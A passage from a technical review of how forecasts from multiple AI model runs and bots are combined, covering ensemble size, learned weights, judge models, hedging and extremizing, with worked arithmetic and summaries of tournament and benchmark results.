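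The design also limits what we can conclude about repeated runs. The cap prevented any allocation from giving all five places to one model, so the winning team's variety was partly guaranteed. Each model also entered the calculation as the average of its three runs, regardless of how many places it had. The winning "five-forecast" team therefore drew on twelve forecasts, three from each of four models. A bot that used only one run of Grok 4 would get a noisier forecast than the one in the test.

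Even a gain of 1.7 points is modest, equivalent to giving the actual outcome 81% instead of 80% on every question. But if a bot already uses several runs, replacing some of them with runs of a different model may cost little or nothing extra. The advice about Grok 4 will date quickly, because new models keep arriving and its successors may not differ from their rivals in the same way.

### Team size in FutureEval

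Metaculus's tournaments provide a larger test, with bots built by different people. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) compares bot teams of many sizes from the spring 2026 tournament. Wilson picked the highest-ranked bots for each team, using the same selection rule as for the standard team of ten, and scored each team against the professionals on the 99 shared questions.

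The top bot alone had a head-to-head score of −4.51. Teams of two to ten bots all scored around −2. The team of four scored highest, but the differences among these teams were too small to show that any one size was best. Scores fell as teams grew beyond ten and levelled off at about 50 bots. Teams of 30, 50, 100 and all 173 bots did clearly worse than the small teams.

The summer tournament showed the same pattern. The top ten bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Wilson found that teams of 30 or more did worse than the top ten. On a yes-or-no question, a team would score −12.08 if it gave 71% to an outcome that the professionals gave 80%, and −0.26 if it gave 79.8%.

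Correlation may explain why the third through tenth bots added so little in spring, since the best bots used the same few models. Among the outside developers who answered Metaculus's survey, all ten of the highest-placed used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model for their final forecasts, and nine used GPT-5.4. Many bots are also ensembles. GreeneiBot2, the spring winner, aggregates several runs. The best open-source bot, nostreambot, takes the median of several companies' models and includes Grok because its forecasts correlate weakly with the others'. It came eleventh, which is encouraging but doesn't show how much Grok contributed. A team of ten such bots may contain dozens of forecasts, so its results don't imply that a developer should stop at ten runs.

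These comparisons also don't isolate the effect of team size. Wilson enlarged the teams by going down the leaderboard, so each larger team was also weaker on average. More than sixty of the 173 spring bots were Metaculus's own, and these share one prompt and mostly get their news from the same search service. A hundred bots that were as accurate as the top ten and did their research independently might have done very well, but no tournament has included such a group.

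### Why weaker members eventually hurt

The arithmetic for a plain mean shows when a newcomer helps. Suppose a team has n members and someone adds one more with equal weight. Let D² be the mean squared gap between the newcomer's forecasts and the team's. By the ambiguity decomposition with unequal weights, the new average beats the old one only if

newcomer's Brier score − team's Brier score < D² × n/(n + 1)

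Adding a weaker bot can therefore improve a team's score if its forecasts differ enough from the team's. For example, if a ten-bot team scores 0.10, a new bot whose forecasts typically differ from the team's by 15 percentage points helps as long as its own score is below about 0.120. A new bot that scores 0.14 would have to differ by more than 21 percentage points.

But a bot's disagreements help only if they partly correct the team's errors, for instance because it found an article that the others had missed. A bot that copies the team's forecast and adds random noise has a Brier score worse than the team's by exactly D², so it always fails the test, however much it disagrees.

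Adding one noisy bot to a team of ten raises the Brier score by only D²/121, and if many added bots have independent noise, most of it cancels. A decline as large as the one in FutureEval more likely comes from faults that the weaker bots share, such as relying on the same incomplete news summary or hedging in the same direction. Averaging in more of these bots gives the shared fault more weight instead of cancelling it. In a plain mean of all 274 summer bots, the ten best would together have under 4% of the weight.

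Metaculus's median protects a team from one stray forecast, but not from a majority of mediocre ones. Suppose five strong bots give an event 88%, 90%, 90%, 92% and 94%, for a median of 90%. Now add six mediocre bots at 60%, 65%, 68%, 70%, 72% and 75%. None of these is an outlier, but they make up six of the eleven forecasts, and the median drops to 75%. If the event happens, the enlarged team scores 18 head-to-head points worse than the original five. The median gives every bot equal weight, so the weaker majority now determines the team's forecast. The team can prevent this by leaving the weaker bots out or giving them less weight.

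## Should the weights be equal, learned or set by another model?

A plain mean gives a weak model as much influence as a strong one. The two main alternatives are to learn weights from each model's record on past questions, or to have another model read all the forecasts and choose a final probability. Learned weights help most when the models differ clearly in accuracy and there are many past questions to learn from. The evidence on having another model choose is contradictory, and the best result for that method is only slightly better than a plain mean.

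### When do unequal weights help?

Suppose two models have Brier scores v₁ and v₂, and D² is the mean squared gap between their forecasts. If the first model gets weight w and the second gets 1 − w, the mix has a Brier score of

w × v₁ + (1 − w) × v₂ − w(1 − w) × D²

This is lowest when

w = ½ + (v₂ − v₁)/(2D²)

If the models are equally accurate, equal weights are best. Otherwise, equal weights score worse than the best weights by (v₂ − v₁)²/(4D²). The table gives an example with two models that score 0.10 and 0.12.

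| Typical gap between forecasts | Score with equal weights | Best weights | Score with best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 0.094 | 0.66 and 0.34 | 0.093 |
| 15 points | 0.104 | 0.94 and 0.06 | 0.100 |
| 10 points | 0.108 | 1.50 and −0.50 | 0.098 |

The plain mean does almost as well as the best weights when the forecasts are far apart. When they are close together, the weaker model adds little, and its best weight can be negative. The combined forecast then lies beyond the better model's forecast, on the side away from the weaker model's. For example, if the better model gives 70% and the weaker one 60%, the combined forecast could be 75%.

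v₁ and v₂ have to be estimated from past questions, and small errors in them can change the weights a lot. When two models' forecasts typically differ by 10 points, the better model's best weight is 1.5 if the true difference in scores is 0.02, but 1.0 if it is 0.01. The weights are least stable when the models' forecasts are similar.

### Can two weaker models match a stronger one?

Peng and colleagues tested learned weights on forecasts that ForecastBench collected between July 2024 and June 2026. Using one version of each model family, they formed 16 overlapping groups of 7 to 18 forecasters, with 70 different forecasters in all. All forecasters in a group had answered the same 1,000 or more subquestions. A subquestion is a single yes-or-no item, and a question about two events contains several, such as whether both happen or only the first. In each group, the team tested whether any two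 weaker forecasters could together match the strongest one, which gave 1,121 pairs across the groups.

Their learned linear pool multiplies each forecast by its own weight and adds the results, capping the total at 100%. The weights can't be negative but don't have to sum to one. For each pair, the team found the weights that gave the lowest Brier score on a random half of the subquestions, then scored the pair on the other half. They did the same with a pool of log odds.

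| Rule for combining a pair | Matched or beat the strongest forecaster | Came within 5% of its score | Did at least as well as both members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned linear pool | 28% | 65% | 96% |
| Learned log-odds pool | 7% | 42% | 91% |
| Plain mean | 6% | 31% | 66% |
| Equal-weight log-odds pool | 5% | 33% | 61% |

The learned linear pool beat the plain mean for 949 of the 1,121 pairs. Four fixed formulas, which theorists designed to limit error when the overlap between forecasters' information is unknown, matched the strongest forecaster for only 3% to 4% of pairs.

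Adding more models helped little. With two models, at least one learned linear pool matched the strongest forecaster in 11 of the 16 groups. The count was 12 with three models and 11 with four or five, even though most groups had many more combinations at those sizes.

A good pair can also be cheaper than a strong model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large together scored 0.152, while Claude 3 Opus, the strongest forecaster in their group, scored 0.180 and cost three times as much per word of input. But only 2 of the 16 groups contained a pair that was cheaper than the strongest forecaster and at least as accurate.

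The team picked each group's strongest forecaster by its score on the test half. That score usually reflects some luck, so the 28% figure is slightly conservative. The figure of 11 groups out of 16 is more generous, because a group counts as a success if any of its pairs matched the strongest forecaster on the test half, and the largest group has 136 pairs. Someone who has to choose a pair beforehand may not choose one that matches.

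The random split is another weakness. A subquestion about whether two events will both happen can fall in the training half while a related one, about whether only the first will happen, falls in the test half. The weights are then partly fitted to outcomes that also determine the test scores. The team avoided this in separate analyses of politics and finance questions by keeping all the parts of a question in the same half. The learned linear pool still matched the strongest forecaster for 22% of 103 politics pairs and 82% of 287 finance pairs, so the overlap can't explain the whole result.

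### How much of the gain comes from rescaling?

The weights for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large were 0.45 and 0.23, which sum to 0.68, so the rule lowers every forecast as well as mixing the two models. If both models forecast 90%, the pooled forecast is 61%, and if both forecast 10%, it is 7%. Lowering helps when models overestimate the chance of a Yes. That is an easy mistake on ForecastBench's older combination questions, because two events can turn out in four ways and only one happens.

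The best pair in each group matched the strongest forecaster more often when its weights summed to well below 1. In nine groups, the best pair's weights sum to about 0.8 or less, and eight of those pairs matched the strongest forecaster. In the other seven groups, the weights sum to between 0.99 and 1.06, so the pool is close to an ordinary weighted average, and only three pairs matched the strongest forecaster.

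The split also follows the age of the models. Claude Haiku 4.5, from late 2025, is in all seven groups with weights near one and in none of the other nine. Pairs of weaker models may therefore help less among recent models than the overall figures suggest. ForecastBench changed its question format at about the same time, so the difference could come from the questions instead.

The most extreme case is in finance, where the best "pair" in one group gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a weight of 0.54 and its partner a weight of zero. This cuts one model's forecast roughly in half rather than pooling two forecasts. It scored 0.201, while the group's strongest forecaster scored 0.247, hardly better than always forecasting 50%.

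Peng and colleagues tested whether rescaling alone could explain their results. They recalibrated each weaker forecaster separately, with a slope and an intercept on its log odds, and took the one with the best test score in each group. This recalibrated forecaster matched the strongest forecaster in 7 of 16 groups, while the best learned pair did so in 11. The recalibrated forecaster matched the best pair in only 2 groups.

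This suggests that pooling adds something beyond rescaling, but the comparison favors the pairs. In the largest group, the best pair was chosen from 136 candidates and the best single forecaster from 17, so the pairs had more chances to score well by luck. The study also didn't recalibrate the strongest forecaster, though the past questions used to fit weights for two weak models could also be used for that. The study shows that a fitted pool usually beats a plain mean of the same two models, but not that two weak models beat a recalibrated strong one.

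Weights that don't sum to one can be useful even when the forecasts are calibrated. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) gives an example with two weather forecasters, illustrated here over 90 days. The first forecaster gives rain a probability of 1/3 for the first 60 days and 2/3 for the last 30. The second gives 2/3 for the first 30 days and 1/3 for the last 60. If both are calibrated, it must rain on two thirds of the days in each of the first and last months, and on none in the middle month.

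It never rains in the middle month, but both forecasters say 1/3, so every weighted average of their forecasts is also 1/3. The rule 2p₁ + 2p₂ − 4/3 gives the correct probability in all three months. Its Brier score is 0.148, compared with 0.204 for the plain mean and 0.222 for either forecaster alone. Peng and colleagues' linear pool has no constant term, so it couldn't learn this rule.

### Learning weights for fifteen models

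Using more models means estimating more weights, which leaves more room for error. Douven fitted two rules for combining the forecasts of his fifteen models. The first was a logistic regression, which gives each model a weight, adds up the weighted probabilities and converts the total into a probability. The second was a small neural network, which can also learn interactions between models. He trained both on 160 older questions and tested them on the 94 that resolved after every model's cutoff.

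| Forecast | Brier score on the 94 questions |
|---|---|
| Plain mean of fifteen models | 0.313 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |

The logistic regression improved on the plain mean by 0.072, but a constant forecast of 50% would have improved on it by 0.063. Most of the regression's gain therefore came from avoiding confident errors. The neural network did worse than the constant forecast.

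The results on individual questions fit this explanation. The logistic regression beat the plain mean on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its lower average came from large gains on a minority of them. The neural network beat the plain mean on 62 questions, but by smaller margins.

To see what the neural network had learned, Douven searched for simple formulas that reproduced its output. The simplest useful one subtracts Claude Haiku 4.5's probability from Gemini Pro's and applies the logistic function to the difference. It scored 0.243, almost as good as the regression on all fifteen models. Douven takes this as evidence that the benefit comes from a few models with complementary errors. But the formula gives 50% whenever the two models agree, even if both give 95%, and its forecasts always stay between 27% and 73%. Its score also isn't a fully independent test, because Douven derived the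 formula from a version of the network trained on about half of the 94 questions.

The learned rules did capture some information that the plain mean missed. Given one event that happened and one that didn't, the logistic regression ranked them correctly 63% of the time and the neural network 66%, while the plain mean was right only half the time. Rescaling the plain mean could not have achieved this, because rescaling doesn't change the ranking.

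Nine of the fifteen weights in the regression were negative. The size of a model's weight was correlated with how independent its errors were (rank correlation 0.48) but hardly at all with its accuracy (−0.08). Douven concludes that the regression exploits differences between models instead of picking the best ones. That may be right, but fitting fifteen similar forecasters to 160 questions would probably also produce negative weights.

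Many of the training questions also resolved before the newer models' cutoffs, so a rule could learn to give a model more weight because it had memorized the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, was right on 70% of questions from before its cutoff and 44% of later ones. Douven points out that this makes the test harder for the learned rules, and that they still beat the plain mean.

### Can another model act as judge?

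A judge can use the reasoning behind each forecast, which no weighting formula uses. If nine runs missed a court ruling and the tenth found it, a good judge should favor the tenth.

The supervising model in *AIA Forecaster* tries to do this with the bot's ten runs, in three steps:

1. It reads the ten forecasts with their reasoning and looks for disagreements, such as two runs that use different historical frequencies for the same kind of event.
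2. It writes search queries that might settle the disagreements, and runs them.
3. It gives a revised probability and rates its confidence that the revision is in the right direction as high, medium or low.

The bot uses the revised probability only when the confidence is high. Otherwise it keeps the plain mean of the ten runs.

The Bridgewater team compared this supervisor with two simpler judges on the same 498 ForecastBench questions. The first had to pick one of the ten forecasts. The second, following a method from Halawi and colleagues, read all ten and wrote its own forecast without searching.

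| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run, no aggregation | 0.1199 |
| Judge picks one of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| Judge writes its own forecast without searching | 0.1168 |
| Plain mean of the ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor that searches and keeps only high-confidence revisions | 0.1125 |

The judge that picked a forecast did only slightly better than a single run, so it could barely tell good runs from bad ones. Picking a single forecast also lost the benefit of averaging. The judge that wrote its own forecast did better, but still worse than the mean. The team read its reasoning and found that it focused too much on outlying forecasts.

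The supervisor with search beat the plain mean by only 0.0015. The two scores come from separate comparisons, whose single-run baselines differ by slightly more than that.

Other results in *AIA Forecaster* also raise doubts about the supervisor. On these questions, the full bot scored 0.1076, and so did the plain mean with the same final rescaling but no supervisor. On the paper's harder set of prediction-market questions, the full bot scored 0.1258, while a version without the supervisor scored 0.1242. The differences are too small to show that the supervisor does harm, but the results don't show a benefit either.

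Murphy tried a similar method with his own bot. He gave a final model the reasoning from all the runs, but not their probabilities, and let it search to resolve disagreements. Its forecasts did worse than the plain mean on ForecastBench questions. He calls this result preliminary and gives no figures.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Murphy's judge had to estimate a probability without seeing the runs' probabilities. If its answer always replaced the mean, it also lacked the Bridgewater bot's main safeguard, which is to keep the mean in doubtful cases. Murphy's bot also already keeps a running summary of the evidence for and against, which may leave a judge with less to fix. Testing the same judge on the same runs, with and without the safeguard, would show how much it matters.

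### How much past data does each method need?

A plain mean needs none. For learned weights, a standard approximation from regression gives a rough idea of the requirement. Estimating k weights from n independent past questions raises the expected Brier score by about

k × (Brier score)/n

compared with knowing the best weights. Peng and colleagues fitted two weights to at least 500 subquestions, at a cost of about 0.0006, which is negligible. Douven fitted fifteen weights to 160 questions with much higher Brier scores, and the same formula gives a cost of about 0.02. Getting that below 0.005 would take more than 700 questions. Douven himself recommends at least 200 to 300 questions from after the models' cutoffs, enough to train the rules without any remembered answers. Related questions count for less than independent ones, so eight forecasts about the same data series on different dates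 are worth fewer than eight questions.

Suppose a developer has 200 resolved questions and wants to weight five models that each score about 0.12. With weights that sum to one, the developer has to estimate four, and estimation error would worsen the score by about 0.0024. If the models are similar in accuracy and their forecasts often differ widely, the best weights might improve the score by only 0.001 or 0.002 over equal ones, so the developer should keep the plain mean.

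A clearly weaker model, however, can be worth leaving out. Suppose two models score 0.10 and 0.14, and their forecasts typically differ by 15 points. Their plain mean scores 0.114, so dropping the weaker model improves the score by 0.014. About 50 questions are enough to detect a difference that large with reasonable confidence, while detecting a difference of 0.005 would take about 1,600. A short track record is therefore good enough for deciding which models to leave out, but not for fine-tuning the weights of those that remain. The record also becomes much less useful whenever a developer replaces one of the models.

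A supervisor model can be used without any past questions, but testing whether it helps takes a great many. If it changes one forecast in ten by 20 points, chance alone would typically move its average score by about 0.002 on a set of 498 questions, which is more than the 0.0015 that Bridgewater's supervisor gained. Confirming a gain of that size would take more than 3,000 questions.

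## Why do averaged forecasts end up too close to 50%?

An average forecast can end up too close to 50% for two reasons. Each run may produce a forecast closer to 50% than its evidence supports, and then the average will be too. Or each forecast may be sound on its own, but the average doesn't reflect how much the forecasters know between them. The first problem needs the same size of correction for one run as for twenty, while the correction for the second depends on how much separate evidence the forecasts are based on, which may be very little for repeated runs of one model.

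### Hedging within a run

*AIA Forecaster* includes two examples of OpenAI's o3 hedging in its written reasoning. One question, from July 2024, was whether César Cielo would still hold the 50-meter freestyle world record a month later. Because the record had stood for 14 years, o3 estimated a 0.13% chance of it falling in any given week. It noted that swimmers tend to break records at major meets and that swimming at the Paris Olympics was about to begin. It also allowed for an error on Wikipedia, the source that would settle the question. It then cut its forecast from 98% to 97% to "hedge these low-but-non-zero unknowns", and the record stood. The other question was whether a corporate bond index would rise over a month, which it did. The model began at 62%, close to the historical frequency of 61%, and then reasoned its way down to 60%.

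Cuts this small barely matter. If the record had a 99% chance of surviving, saying 97% instead of 98% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0003. The Bridgewater team believes that hedging is often much larger, with a model saying 60% when the true probability is 85%. That would worsen the expected score by about 0.06. Nobody can observe the true probability of a single event, so large hedges can be detected only across many forecasts, when events forecast at 60% happen far more often than that. The team also found that rewording the prompt did little to reduce the hedging.

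FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes a more extreme case. In October 2025, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for the probability that New York's mayoral election would draw more than 1.3 million ballots. The primary had drawn 1.1 million, and general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many as primaries, which implies 1.34 million. The agent did this calculation but called the ratio "unstable across cycles" and forecast 25%, and more than 2 million people ended up voting.

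The model's calculation pointed to Yes but its forecast was on the No side, which is a different fault from hedging toward 50%. Pushing the forecast away from 50% would have made it worse. The same is true of two more of FutureSearch's examples, an 8% forecast for a UN Security Council ceasefire resolution and a 10% forecast for confirmed contact between the US and Venezuelan governments, both of which happened. All these cases come from an audit of the agent's worst forecasts, so they can't show how common the fault is.

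The usual explanation for hedging is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. The Bridgewater team calls this the likely source. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, suggests that the same training causes overconfidence, because people may prefer answers that sound sure. Both effects are plausible, so we can't use this explanation to predict whether a new model will hedge or be overconfident.

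### Are recent models too cautious or too confident?

Nel gave five models 300 questions from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market. All the questions resolved after October 1, 2025, around or after the models' training cutoffs. The models saw only each question and its description, without search or the market price. They had to answer yes or no and state a confidence, and the prompt told them to be calibrated.

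| Model | Average confidence | Correct answers | Gap in points | Wrong when over 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 | 15% |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 | 28% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 | 32% |

All five models were more confident than accurate, although the gap for Claude Opus 4.5 is small enough that chance could explain it. But Opus was clearly overconfident when it gave low probabilities. Seven of the 36 events it rated below 10% happened, compared with the two or so its forecasts implied.

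Nel's headline calibration errors, which reach 0.395 for GPT-5.2, are much less reliable than the figures in the table. The prompt asked for the probability of "yes", but most of the models seem to have stated their confidence in the answer they chose. GPT-5.2 answered "yes" only 69 times, yet 299 of its 300 numbers were above 50%. Reading 95% confidence in "no" as a 95% probability of "yes" makes a good forecast score very badly. The table avoids this problem because it compares each model's confidence with whether its chosen answer was right.

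Models that had more information did better. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) gave models a news digest and the current Kalshi price for 1,367 events, three quarters of them in sports. The five featured models had calibration errors ranging from 0.041 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.067 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 0.069 for the market. Part of the models' good calibration may come from the market price they were shown. Calibration error also ignores direction, so an error of 0.05 could come from forecasts that are too close to 50% or too far from it.

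Yang and colleagues describe the models as more conservative than the market, especially Llama 4 Scout, which rarely matched the market's near-certain prices. But they compared the models with the market only on markets that resolved Yes, where a calibrated forecaster with less information will also look conservative. Suppose a calibrated market prices half of all events at 90% and half at 10%, while a model with no information forecasts 50% every time. Both are calibrated, but among the events that happen, the market's average price is 82% and the model's average forecast is still 50%.

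The same caution applies to Metaculus's early tournaments, where the professionals gave forecasts below 2% and above 90% while the bots' forecasts stayed closer to 50%. The bots' forecasts may have been underconfident, or they may have been based on less information, which would justify staying closer to 50%.

Other evidence from 2025 points toward overconfidence. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports that models were typically overconfident, especially about events they considered likely. GPT-4.1 was close to calibrated up to about 70%, but its accuracy fell sharply above that. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that, among the winning bots in Metaculus's fall 2025 tournament, the practice most strongly correlated with doing well was setting a maximum and minimum forecast (0.48). That suggests extreme forecasts hurt scores, but the tournament's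 log score penalizes a single confident mistake so heavily that these limits could help even a bot whose forecasts are usually too close to 50%.

Models may be overconfident when they forecast from memory but calibrated, or somewhat underconfident, when they have good evidence. This would fit most of these results. Bridgewater's bot, which hedged, ran its own searches, while Nel's models were given no evidence. But the studies also differ in their models, prompts and questions, so this explanation is a guess until someone tests the same models with and without search. The evidence that language models hedge is too mixed to justify extremizing a new bot's forecasts without checking its record.

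### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident

Even without hedging, a weighted average of calibrated forecasts is never calibrated if the forecasts differ, as Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts*. The average also lacks sharpness, meaning it uses high and low probabilities too little.

To calculate the size of the effect for a plain mean, we start with one calibrated forecaster. A straight line fitted to outcomes (0 or 1) against that forecaster's probabilities has a slope of 1, because events forecast at 70% happen ten percentage points more often than events forecast at 60%. This means the covariance between forecast and outcome equals the variance of the forecasts.

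Now plot the outcomes against the average forecast, p̄. Its covariance with the outcome is the mean of the individual forecasters' variances. Its own variance is smaller than that by exactly d, the mean squared distance between the individual forecasts and their average. The slope of the new line is therefore

(variance of p̄ + d) / (variance of p̄) = 1 + d/(variance of p̄)

If the forecasters ever disagree, the slope is above 1. Events then happen more often than the average forecast implies when that average is above the overall frequency of Yes, and less often when it is below. That frequency may be far from 50%.

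Guo and colleagues' two weather forecasters are an extreme case. Their disagreement d is 1/54 and the variance of their average is 1/162, so the slope is 4. This matches the rule that gave the correct probabilities, 2p₁ + 2p₂ − 4/3, which is four times the average minus 4/3.

The effect is much smaller for repeated runs of one model. The standard deviation between runs of Bridgewater's bot is about 7 points, which makes d about 0.005. If the average forecast varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 25 points, the slope is about 1.08. An average 20 points above the overall frequency of Yes should then be moved to 21.5 points above it.

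Even that adjustment may be too large, because the formula assumes that each run is calibrated. If runs differ only through random noise around one shared judgment, each run is slightly overconfident, since the noise moves some forecasts closer to 0% or 100% than the evidence justifies. Averaging cancels the noise and leaves the shared judgment, so if that judgment is calibrated, the average needs no extremizing.

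### Noise at the ends of the scale, and missing information

In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) tried to explain why extremizing had improved the average forecasts of human crowds.

The first reason is that probabilities are bounded at 0 and 100%. If the evidence supports 95%, an error upward can add at most 5 points, while an error downward can subtract up to 95. Suppose one forecaster says 95% and two others err by 2 in opposite directions on the log-odds scale, giving 99.3% and 72%. The mean is 89%. The median and the log-odds pool are both 95%, so changing the pooling rule fixes this problem without extremizing. The problem is also smaller when the forecasts are closer together. With errors of 0.5 instead of 2, the mean is 94.6%.

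The second reason is missing information. A forecaster who has seen only part of the evidence should stay closer to 50%, because the rest might point the other way. This caution isn't a bias, and it can make the individual forecaster better calibrated. But other members of the group may have seen some of what this forecaster missed. If they all lean the same way for different reasons, the group has grounds for more confidence than any one member does. The mean, the median and the log-odds pool don't add that confidence, because they all keep the individual's level of caution.

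Baron and colleagues looked for both effects in the first year of a large forecasting tournament on international events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. For each of 80 questions, they split the forecasters by self-rated expertise. They then multiplied the log odds of each group's forecast by a constant, and found the constant that gave the best Brier score.

| Group | Best factor for the mean | Best factor for the median |
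|---|---|---|
| More expert | 2.43 | 1.78 |
| Less expert | 3.08 | 2.34 |

The median needs less extremizing than the mean, which is consistent with noise at the ends of the scale affecting only the mean. Experts also need less than non-experts, as expected if they are missing less information. The team chose these factors after seeing the outcomes, so they are more useful for checking the theory than as settings to copy. The factors were also fitted to forecasts from people who had different information. In the same model, if all the forecasters know that they have all the available information, the right factor for the median is 1.

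### Independent and shared evidence

Two forecasters each start at 50% and move to 70%. The mean, median and log-odds pool of their forecasts are all 70%. Whether 70% is the right combined forecast depends on what each of them has read.

Suppose two forecasters start at 50% and each moves to 70% after finding a piece of evidence. Each piece must be 7/3 times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. If the two pieces are independent, someone who knew both would use Bayes' rule to multiply the starting odds of 1:1 by 7/3 twice, which gives 49:9, or about 84%. If both forecasters read the same article, there is only one piece of evidence and the right answer is 70%.

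In most real cases, the two forecasts share some of their evidence and the rest is independent. The table shows the correct combined forecast for such cases, with evidence measured in log odds.

| Share of each forecaster's evidence that the other also has | Right combination |
|---|---|
| None | 84% |
| Half | 78% |
| Four fifths | 73% |
| All | 70% |

*Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* argues for extremizing away from the base rate, the usual frequency of such events, instead of away from 50%. Suppose the base rate is 20%, and two forecasters with independent evidence each say 30%. Both have evidence that the event is more likely than usual, so the right combination is 42%. Extremizing away from 50% would instead lower the forecast below 30%. The paper's own method made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data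 set. This happened much more often when some forecasts were above the base rate and others below it.

Repeated runs of one model belong near the bottom of the table. They share everything the model learned in training, and some bots also give every run the same articles. In Aitchison and colleagues' test, for example, agreement among one model's three runs added no new facts. If all the runs give 70%, the only reason to go higher is that the model tends to hedge, forecasting 70% when its evidence supports a higher probability.

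The case for extremizing is somewhat stronger when a bot searches afresh on every run, because each run may find something new. But the runs use the same search engine and tend to find the same prominent pages, so ten runs provide far fewer than ten independent sources. It's also possible that only a minority of runs find the useful information. In the WorldAtlas example, only one run of five took account of the static maps. The outcome was No, so extremizing the mean of 57% would have made the forecast less accurate.

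A developer with enough resolved questions can tell the two causes apart by comparing single runs with averages. If single runs are already too close to 50%, the model is hedging. If single runs are calibrated and the average becomes more underconfident as runs are added, the runs are using different information. Forecasts from different models, or from bots with different search tools, are more likely to show the second pattern.

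### Did trimming make Halawi's bot too cautious?

People disagreed about why the early bot that Halawi and colleagues built in 2024 looked underconfident. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader pointed out that the bot looked this way below 10% and above 90%. The reader suspected that the cause was the trimmed mean that combined its six forecasts, and asked whether the team had tried extremizing.

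The team replied that they had not explicitly tried extremizing. They said that averaging the bot's forecasts with the human crowd's had given better Brier scores than either alone, and that this had much the same effect as extremizing for forecasts below 10%. Elsewhere in the discussion, they said that the models avoided extreme values, such as those under 5%, even when the evidence supported them. That would mean the individual forecasts were already too cautious before any trimming.

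The arithmetic gives little reason to think that trimming in particular caused the excess caution. Near the ends of the scale, the outlier is usually the forecast closest to 50%, and trimming removes it. If six forecasts are 2%, 3%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 20%, the plain mean is 6.2%, while dropping the highest and lowest leaves a mean of 3.8%. A plain mean would probably have been even more cautious. The improvement from adding the crowd doesn't settle the cause either, because the crowd also brought information that the bot lacked. A direct test would have compared the calibration of the six separate forecasts with that of their average.

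The team added that avoiding extreme values doesn't necessarily harm calibration. Suppose a bot gives 5% to every event in a set where half have a 1% chance of happening and half have a 9% chance. The bot is calibrated but discriminates poorly, and extremizing would only make it overconfident about the riskier half.

### The lean toward "yes"

Early models also gave too much probability to Yes, which can look like poor calibration in general. In the test of twelve models from 2023, the average forecast was 12 percentage points above the share of events that happened.

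Pushing forecasts away from 50% can't correct an upward lean, and near the middle of the scale it makes the error worse. If the evidence supports 45% and the model's forecast is 57%, the lean has moved the forecast to the wrong side of 50%. Doubling its log odds then raises it to 64%. Correcting the lean requires shifting every forecast down, including those already below 50%.

Language models do not always lean toward Yes. On Nel's questions, the probabilities recorded for Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 44%, and 40% of the events happened, a gap that chance could produce. FutureSearch's examples from Opus 4.6 mostly show the opposite fault, with low probabilities for events that did happen. A developer can check for a lean by comparing a bot's average forecast with the share of its questions that resolved Yes. This check is worth doing before extremizing, because a lean in either direction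 puts some forecasts on the wrong side of 50%, and extremizing pushes those further from the truth.

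## How do extremizing and Platt scaling work?

Extremizing and Platt scaling use the same formula. Both convert a probability p to log odds, multiply by a slope b, add an intercept a, and convert the result back to a new probability q:

ln(q/(1 − q)) = a + b × ln(p/(1 − p))

To extremize, people usually set the intercept to zero and choose a slope above 1. In Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999, they usually estimate both the intercept and the slope from past forecasts and their outcomes.

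### What the slope and the intercept do

In terms of odds, the slope is a power and the intercept is a multiplier. A slope of 2 turns odds of 3:1 into 9:1, while an intercept of ln 2 turns them into 6:1. Papers on human crowds often write the same formula as

q = δpᵇ / (δpᵇ + (1 − p)ᵇ)

where δ is eᵃ. Peker and Wilkening (2024), in *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Meta-beliefs*, call this the linear log-odds transformation.

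Take the five runs from earlier, at 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.85. Their log odds average 0.891, so the log-odds pool is 0.709. Multiplying 0.891 by the square root of 3, a popular slope, gives 1.543, which converts back to 0.824. Multiplying each run's log odds by the slope before averaging gives the same answer, because

b × (average of the log odds) = average of (b × log odds)

Extremizing a log-odds pool is therefore the same as Platt scaling that pool with an intercept of zero, as *AIA Forecaster* also shows. With a plain mean, the order of averaging and scaling matters. Averaging the five probabilities and then applying the slope gives 81.3%, while applying the slope to each run and then averaging gives 79.8%. Bridgewater's bot applies the slope last, to a single probability. A formula that pooled the original runs would ignore any revision by the supervising model.

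The intercept corrects a bias toward Yes or No. An intercept of −0.48 lowers the 57% forecast in the earlier example to the correct 45%. It also lowers a 90% forecast to 85% and a 10% forecast to 6%.

In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), Platt scaling raised the share of Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts on the right side of 50% from 79.9% to 82.7%. This increase requires an intercept, because a slope alone never moves a forecast across 50%.

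A fitted slope above 1 usually means the forecasts were underconfident, and a slope below 1 usually means they were overconfident. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a study of prediction-market prices, notes that this interpretation is clearest when the intercept is near zero. With a slope of 1.5 and an intercept of 1, for example, a 40% forecast becomes 60%. The main problem with the original forecast was that it was on the wrong side of 50%, not that it was underconfident.

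### When does a more extreme forecast score better?

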